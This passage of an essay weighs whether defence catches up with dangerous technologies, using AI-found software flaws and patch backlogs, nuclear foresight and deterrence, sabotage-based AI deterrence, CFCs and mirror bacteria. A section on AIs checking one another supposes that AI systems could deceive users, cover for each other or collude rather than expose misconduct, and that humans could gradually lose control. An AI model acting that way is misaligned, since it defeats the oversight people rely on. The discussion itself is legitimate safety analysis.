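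If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones, according to Clubic. That is 54% more than the 884 that Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives for all of 2025. The share can also fall without anyone becoming safer, if more organisations start to file records of minor flaws. For that reason, the makers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such counts, refuse to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded ones.

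Other evidence is less alarming. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise by July. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication held steady at about 200 in the first half of the year. The share of flaws in its catalogue that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. That fall is the best evidence for the balancing claim, because it suggests that defenders were more often finding the flaws first. However, attackers can also read the published reports, and the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

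Nearly all of this more reassuring evidence predates the autumn surge. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, so if its counts are comparable, the monthly number more than doubled after June.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, examined the 2 November version and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but marked only 15 more as fixed.

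The dashboard that accompanies the ledger gives a higher figure of 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). One possible reason is that Anthropic usually withholds the details of a flaw for about 45 days after a patch appears. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's figures, patches rose by 49% between his two counts and findings by 45%. Because patches started from a much lower base, Anthropic's models still produced about 57 new findings for each new patch.

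Finding software flaws is easier to scale up than fixing them. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model, each on a different part of the code, and a computer can often confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Fixing a flaw takes work from several people. Somebody has to reproduce it, check whether others have already reported it, judge how serious it is and write to the maintainer. The maintainer has to change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

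In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws, about one in six. Searching ten times as much would have lengthened the queue without producing many more patches.

Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by letting maintainers sort the findings themselves, but this shifts the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from the company. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. A volunteer may need as long to dismiss a false alarm as to confirm a real flaw. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports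 that the model rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new scanning tool, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. But many large organisations still have a wide gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws by October, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches for them. One patch can remove several flaws, so the share of flaws repaired is probably higher than the 7% calculated from these figures.

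### When more spending starts to favour defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both spend more, the extra spending helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an invader can get through gaps in a border until the defending army is large enough to cover all of it. In software, attackers who search very little find almost nothing. As both sides search more, attackers find flaws that the defenders have missed, but with enough searching, the defenders find nearly everything first.

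Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, which rises with spending. If defenders fix everything they find before anyone attacks, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average. This number peaks at 25 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 1 when p is 0.99.

But defenders in 2026 did not fix every flaw they found. If they fix a fraction f of them in time, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − f × p) flaws. The table compares f = 100%, 50% and 12%, the last calculated from Anthropic's dashboard (629 out of 5,087).

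| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 47.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall only once f × p passes one half. In this model, if defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, better searching on both sides always helps the attackers. The later phase that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore depends on repair as well as searching. Open-source software as a whole looked far from that phase in 2026, but Chrome and Firefox, whose makers employ people to fix the flaws they find, were probably much closer.

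The calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. Many of the reports on the dashboard were recent, so more patches will follow. Defenders also don't need to fix every flaw equally quickly if they can tell which ones attackers will want. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines reachable from the internet. In the forecast that Help Net Security describes, the number of flaws needing urgent action stayed flat while the total surged.

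The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently could be wrong in either direction. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who patch quickly and hurts those who leave a known flaw open. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so separate searches do overlap. He also took a rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated the company's own earlier ones, so the rise is weak evidence.

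Defenders have one lasting advantage, because a patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it and attackers then need a new one. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond, where good ideas run out and AI progress slows. If flaws run out in the same way, software gets safer. The curl result suggests that they can, since earlier AI tools had left little for Mythos Preview to find. The Firefox result suggests the opposite, since Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws there as Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. New code also adds flaws, and AI assistants now write a lot of it, including throwaway programs whose flaws never reach a public catalogue.

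### Building the defence first

Defenders' chances also depend on the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every technology will eventually be invented, it matters whether a vaccine arrives before the weapon it protects against. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar case for building technologies that make defending easier than attacking, including in computer security. He prefers ones that don't depend on a central authority.

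Mythos Preview didn't fit this advice neatly. The same skills serve attack and defence, so Anthropic could not build the defensive capability before the offensive one. It could only choose who got the model first, and that head start lasts until other people have something similar.

The head start was short. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long cyber operation, Mythos Preview completed 29% of tasks. In October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attempts (68%) with the safeguards set for approved security testers. The two tests may not have used the same setup, but the gap is large, and Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the general public. For customers without approval, its filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. By October, filters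 rather than restricted access to the model protected the public from this ability, and filters protect people only if every developer of a comparable model uses them.

Defenders could use the head start only as fast as they could patch. The model could help find flaws and write patches, but human time to check and release the patches was scarcer than model use. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of model use at the launch but donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations. A defence-first policy in Bostrom's sense would have put much more of the money into checking and releasing patches, ideally before the model existed.

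Buterin's preference for defences without a central authority was also hard to satisfy, because Anthropic and the US government jointly decide which organisations may use Anthropic's models with the fewest restrictions. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for defensive access, but individual researchers can't get the access needed to simulate attacks. Central control probably kept the models' abilities from some attackers in the first months, but it also let one company and one government choose who could defend themselves best.

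### Where repair is slow

Bostrom (2019) challenges the balancing claim more directly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, since on his account there is no guarantee that every technology has a defence. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon in a kitchen from common materials. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at international cooperation.

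AI that finds software flaws was not a black ball in 2026. That is only slight evidence about the rest of the urn, since the hypothesis requires just one black ball. The year is more useful for showing why this ball wasn't black. A typical attack did limited damage, so people survived to make repairs, and a repair, once written, could be copied with almost no effort.

Even some software doesn't meet these conditions. In November, Clubic reported on a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker had stopped issuing patches in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, and the first attempted attack on VulnCheck's decoys came 100 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. French investigators had found controllers of the same family among the equipment that saboteurs compromised at about 700 supermarkets, an attack that France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary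 Guards. Publishing a flaw in such a device helps attackers but not owners, who can only disconnect or replace it.

Disease is an even harder case, because nobody can send a patch to eight billion immune systems. In 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing took until December, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time. AI could shorten the design stage further without changing the rest much. Nuclear weapons have no patch either, and rivals hold them in check mainly by threatening retaliation. The record in software therefore supports the claim that defence can catch up if people can copy a repair easily and install it quickly, and if the first attacks leave them able to do so. It doesn't support the same claim about every dangerous technology.

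### The trend that would settle it for software

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument implies that attackers will exploit more flaws while the search for flaws outpaces repair, and fewer once repair catches up. The rise in exploited flaws during 2026 is consistent with the first phase, but also with a lasting advantage for attackers.

The claim about defence would fail for software if attackers kept exploiting more and more flaws in well-maintained programs for several years after they and defenders had comparable AI, particularly if they exploited a growing share of those flaws before anyone had published them. The claim would be supported if each stronger model found fewer serious flaws than the last in the same programs, and attackers then exploited fewer.

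## Nuclear weapons: foreseen, built and held in check by rivals

Cities cannot be made safe against nuclear bombs, so any balance has to come from foresight, which might stop people from building the bombs, or from rivalry, which might stop people from using them. Scientists warned about atomic explosives decades before anyone knew how to make one, and rival states have held nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war.

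### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's patent

The warnings began almost as soon as physicists understood radioactivity. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many of them. In 1903, the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. In a 1914 lecture, the physicist Ernest Rutherford responded to a recent H. G. Wells novel that described atomic bombs. He thought the prospect unpromising.

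By 1933, Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist. The year before, two members of his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released. Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine, and he was right about the means available in 1933.

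The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, read the remark and kept thinking about it. By his own account, the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him on a walk that autumn. The walk is usually dated to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though historians dispute this. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would involve more than 10²⁴ nuclei, about as many as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

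Szilard didn't know of any such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had shown to exist, and it didn't describe a workable bomb or reactor. Still, he persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". In 1935, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money. He had predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

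Szilard was right about the danger but wrong about the mechanism, so in 1935 a sensible listener had no good way to tell his warning from a crank's. One person's foresight does little unless the people who would have to act on it can recognise it.

### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, immediately asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely possibility and to Szilard meant assuming it was real and taking precautions.

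The next question was whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were running experiments that could answer it, one at Columbia University with Fermi and Szilard, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard wrote to Joliot in February that he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

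At the end of March, Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The Columbia group had already asked its journal to wait, two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

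The French refused. They disliked secrecy on principle, feared that others would publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. And they thought the secret was already out, because an American news release had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had made the same discovery. On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). According to Weart, this paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

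Conditions for restraint will rarely be better than they were that spring. The two groups with the key result knew each other personally and feared the same dictator, yet one refusal ended the plan.

Secrecy worked better a year later, once war had begun. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suits a reactor, and Columbia's George Pegram persuaded an angry Fermi to hold the figure back. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was vetting every American paper on fission, with no government involvement. Weart concludes that late secrecy may be far better than none. However, this secrecy kept the knowledge from Germany and the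 Soviet Union while Americans went on using it, so it changed who would build the bomb first, much as restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in 2026.

### Why the warning sped up the work

The physicists who most feared the bomb were among those who did most to start its development. In 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein prompted the American government to set up a committee on uranium. In Britain, George Thomson responded to the French paper by warning his government and starting his own experiments.

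If Germany was building a bomb, an Allied bomb seemed the only answer to it, and if Germany wasn't, an unnecessary Allied bomb would cost mostly money. So each side had reason to hurry whatever the other was doing, and the more seriously it took the danger, the stronger that reason was. Foreseeing the danger restrains a builder only if he expects his rivals to hold back too. Otherwise it creates positive feedback, because fear drives one side to do research that gives the other side more to fear.

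The German project never came close to building a bomb. When this became clear late in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project on grounds of conscience, but nearly everyone else stayed. By then the work had its own momentum, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose.

### Two calculations by the bomb's makers

Foresight also covers narrower questions, such as what a device will do when someone sets it off. In an extreme case, the bomb's makers had to consider whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, in a reaction that spread until it burned the whole atmosphere.

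Physicists had concluded before the first test, in July 1945, that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three assumed that every collision caused a reaction and that each reaction released the most energy possible. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air.

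They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the sea contains.

The other calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted five to six megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and caused the worst radiological disaster in American history.

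The usual explanation, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* repeats, is that the designers misjudged the lithium in the fuel. About 40% of it was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a fusion fuel. They supposedly assumed the rest, lithium-7, was nearly inert. Some evidence supports this. A paper published on the day of the test put the chance of a tritium-producing reaction in lithium-7 at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July Los Alamos had raised its own figure more than sixfold.

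But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. Modern simulations of the test at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results using that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how these described materials under extreme pressure, and say that the reason may never be fully understood. This is more worrying than the old explanation, because designers can add an overlooked reaction to their calculations, but seventy years later their successors still can't say for certain what went wrong.

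An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of about 2.5, would have exceeded a safety margin of 1.6. The calculation about the atmosphere was safer than this suggests, because its makers chose pessimistic values for every uncertain number and needed only to show that a limit held. Bravo's designers had to predict the actual yield, and their estimate could be too high or too low. Foresight is more reliable when people can calculate a worst case.

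### How nuclear deterrence works

Once two hostile states have nuclear weapons, each may be able to stop the other from using them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe this logic for the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither side attacked first, because it could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. This deterrence depends on three conditions.

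- **Forces that survive.** A first strike must leave the victim with enough weapons to retaliate. The number need not be large. If an attacker destroys 99% of 1,000 warheads, ten are left, and ten can destroy ten cities. Submarines are valuable because an attacker can't easily find them.
- **Attribution.** The victim has to know whom to strike back at. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but a bomb hidden in a shipping container has no return address.
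- **Time to decide.** A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the continents, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Leaders who believe that their weapons will not survive have minutes in which to use them or lose them.

These conditions nearly failed at least twice. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

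On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

In both cases, disaster was prevented by somebody's decision to wait, not by the threat of retaliation. That threat created the danger, because it led both sides to keep weapons ready. Individual restraint therefore deserves part of the credit that people give to the balance between rivals.

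### What survival can tell the survivors

Deterrence has worked since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but that record is only weak evidence that it is safe. The table illustrates this, assuming the same risk of nuclear war every year.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
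| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is 24 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as if it is 5%, so it is strong evidence against 5%. It is only twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The record is therefore only weak evidence about whether nuclear war in the next century is unlikely, as a yearly risk of 0.1% implies, or more likely than not, as 1% implies.

Even these figures may overstate the evidence, because only survivors can look back at the record. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone able to ask about the risk would see an unbroken peace, however high the risk had been. A war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors, so the record is still some evidence. Suppose it would have left a tenth as many people to look back, and that we reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who might have been looking back. The evidence against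 a 5% risk then falls from 24 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason, but anyone who relies on the record needs to address the problem.

Near misses are better evidence because people survive to study them. If the world had faced ten crises, each with a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding war. The 10% is a guess, though, and stories of lone heroes may exaggerate the risk. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

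### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable a project to build it before it succeeded, at first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by physically attacking the data centres. A state that expected this would not make a bid for dominance.

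*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that such projects are easy targets. Data centres on this scale are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published by RAND, Michael Mazarr writes that the proposal reverses Cold War logic. Peace during the Cold War depended on each side's secure second strike, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM consists of first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it therefore needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since sabotage stops a project whoever carried it out. But Iran could not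 do comparable damage in return, whereas China and the United States could do each other great damage, and an unexplained data centre fire would give both a reason to assume the worst.

Critics have raised three further objections. First, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If a state thinks it has a 30% chance of finishing before the saboteurs succeed, trying leaves it far ahead 30% of the time and no worse off than if it had given up the rest of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against sabotage takes money and time, and that a state which continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions and justifies stronger action. Their reply supports using sabotage to delay projects, which can be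 valuable, and treating the worst offenders harshly, but it doesn't show that most states would be deterred from trying.

Another objection is that nobody knows where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja put it at fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published *Refining MAIM* (2025), worries that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years. They add that a vague line can still deter, since nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But everyone can see a blackout, while progress in AI research is hard to measure. Even METR's staff, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide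 range for its speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside, and a mistake could lead to war.

Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with growing paranoia. *The Jackpot Jinx*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation, transparency and inspection would reduce them. They are right that rivals might attack each other's projects even without a written doctrine. But their remedies require cooperation, and states that can agree to inspect each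 other's data centres have less need to sabotage them.

The main alternative applies the idea of a survivable second strike to AI. Mazarr would have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, then spread out and protect their systems so that no attack would be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly favours resilience over either winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's view depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side gets far ahead. If it does arrive that way, resilience is the safer plan. But it has a drawback that nuclear submarines don't, because dispersed and well-defended data centres are harder for outsiders to stop if the AI inside them turns out to be the danger.

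### Many AIs checking one another

The same hope exists for AI systems. If several companies and states have systems of similar ability, one that tried to seize power would face all the others. Chalmers allowed for this kind of control by peers. It is a reasonable argument against a takeover by a single AI, as long as no system gets far ahead and the others act against any system that tries to seize power.

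Neither condition is certain. Rapid progress at one laboratory could widen the gap between rivals, and AI systems may fail together because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If a flaw leads one copy of a model to deceive its users, it probably leads the copies monitoring it to do the same. Two systems with aims that people would reject might also gain more by making a deal than by exposing each other.

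Even a lasting balance among AIs need not protect people. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. The balance among the three survived, but Poland ceased to exist as a state. The Marshall Islanders were similarly harmed in 1954, when a nuclear test spread fallout over their islands as part of the arms race that kept the two superpowers from attacking each other.

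Those who trust in competition can reply that rivalry among companies usually helps their customers, because customers have money that the companies want and can take it elsewhere. People would benefit from rivalry among AIs as long as they kept a comparable power, such as being able to replace a system or cut off its electricity. But competition may weaken that power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control gradually, with no AI ever seizing it, as companies and states hand over more decisions to AIs to keep up with rivals that have already done so.

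### Signs of a working check

AI laboratories would succeed where the physicists of 1939 failed if one of them found a dangerous result and persuaded every comparable laboratory to withhold it, and none used the delay to build the technology in secret. A public warning about an AI capability would repeat the failure of 1939 if it led governments to fund a race for that capability.

The strongest evidence for deterrence between states would be a leading AI project slowing down or admitting inspectors because a rival objected. If the victim of the first serious sabotage instead hid its data centres and sped up, that would be strong evidence against deterrence. The claim that many AIs would keep one another in check is easier to test, because developers can already set models to monitor one another. Models covering for one another would weaken the claim. It would be stronger if they reported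 misconduct by copies of themselves as reliably as by other companies' models, and kept doing so as they became more capable.

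## Ozone-destroying chemicals and mirror bacteria: what inventors foresaw

Szilard foresaw the danger of a nuclear chain reaction, but a rival laboratory was about to publish and a war was months away. People who trust in foresight can reply that inventors usually have more time than he did. The writer Jesus Diaz made the strongest form of their claim in a 2023 *Fast Company* article on AI, arguing that nobody need fear the well-known disaster scenarios because "if we can imagine them, we can also ward them off". Diaz was still worried, because he thought the real danger lay in whatever nobody had imagined.

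Warding off a danger takes four steps:

1. Somebody sees what kind of harm the technology could do.
2. Somebody works out how the harm would happen. Until then, other experts have little reason to believe the warning, and nobody knows what to change.
3. Somebody estimates when it would happen, so that people can weigh it against more urgent problems.
4. Those who control the technology change or abandon it in time.

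The strong claim assumes that once people have managed the first step, they will manage the rest.

### CFCs: a danger nobody could have looked up

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as coolants. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, and his colleagues looked for a gas that was neither flammable nor poisonous, and chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 he demonstrated their safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. He had tested for the two dangers he knew about, and he was right that CFCs posed neither.

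CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the ground from that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

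Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked this out in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years. Neither had any part in making them. Rowland had become curious about where the gases ended up after the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of them in the air. Lovelock had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. Midgley could hardly have foreseen the danger in 1930, because Sydney Chapman published the first account of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone that same year, and chemists recognised chlorine's role only in the 1970s.

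Molina and Rowland got the harm and the basic mechanism right but the timing wrong. They expected a gradual loss over many decades, but in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its station had fallen by more than a third. No forecast had included the reactions responsible, which take place on the surfaces of ice clouds that form in the polar cold.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In September 1987, two years after the report of the ozone hole, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would have halved CFC production by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had agreed on what caused the hole. Later amendments turned the halving into a phase-out. It helped a great deal that a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could hope to sell the substitutes. The ozone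 layer is now slowly recovering.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought people had been extremely lucky that the industry developed CFCs rather than bromine compounds. By modern estimates, a bromine atom in the stratosphere destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen reckoned that bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody chose chlorine with ozone in mind, so it was luck that gave Molina, Rowland and the diplomats years to work on the problem.

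### Leaded petrol: a danger people did imagine

CFCs don't refute Diaz, because nobody had imagined the harm. Leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, is a harder case for Diaz. In 1921 Midgley discovered that a lead compound stops car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley had to take time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In 1924, workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The following year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would come on so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

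Henderson took the first three steps within a few years of the invention, but the United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) lists leaded petrol, CFCs, DDT and asbestos as dangers that people did not understand well enough until too late. That is true of CFCs. Another of his explanations fits leaded petrol better: "the benefits seemed too large, the harms too easy to contest". People could imagine the danger but still failed to prevent it for 70 years.

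### Mirror bacteria: from a letter in 1992 to a warning in 2024

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. None exists, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that one could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

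In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had held making a mirror bacterium as a long-term goal, argued that nobody should ever make one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the fact that living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread like an invasive species. People could develop some countermeasures but could not deploy them across the whole living world. Designing a mirror bacterium to survive only in a laboratory would not help, because accidents happen and somebody else could remove the safeguard. The benefits would be small, since chemists can already make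 useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living organism.

The kind of harm mirror bacteria could do was already known. In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, a letter in *Science* pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life and asked its would-be makers to consider this before they started. They went ahead without doing so. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation, which awarded $4 million for the work that year. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that no immunologists or infectious-disease specialists were there.

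The warning came from outside that group. The funder Open Philanthropy paid Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, and he began to suspect that nobody had seriously examined the risk from mirror bacteria. In 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, hoping for the same, consulted immunologists and ecologists, but none of them could find a flaw. The group that formed around them spent months trying to refute the idea.

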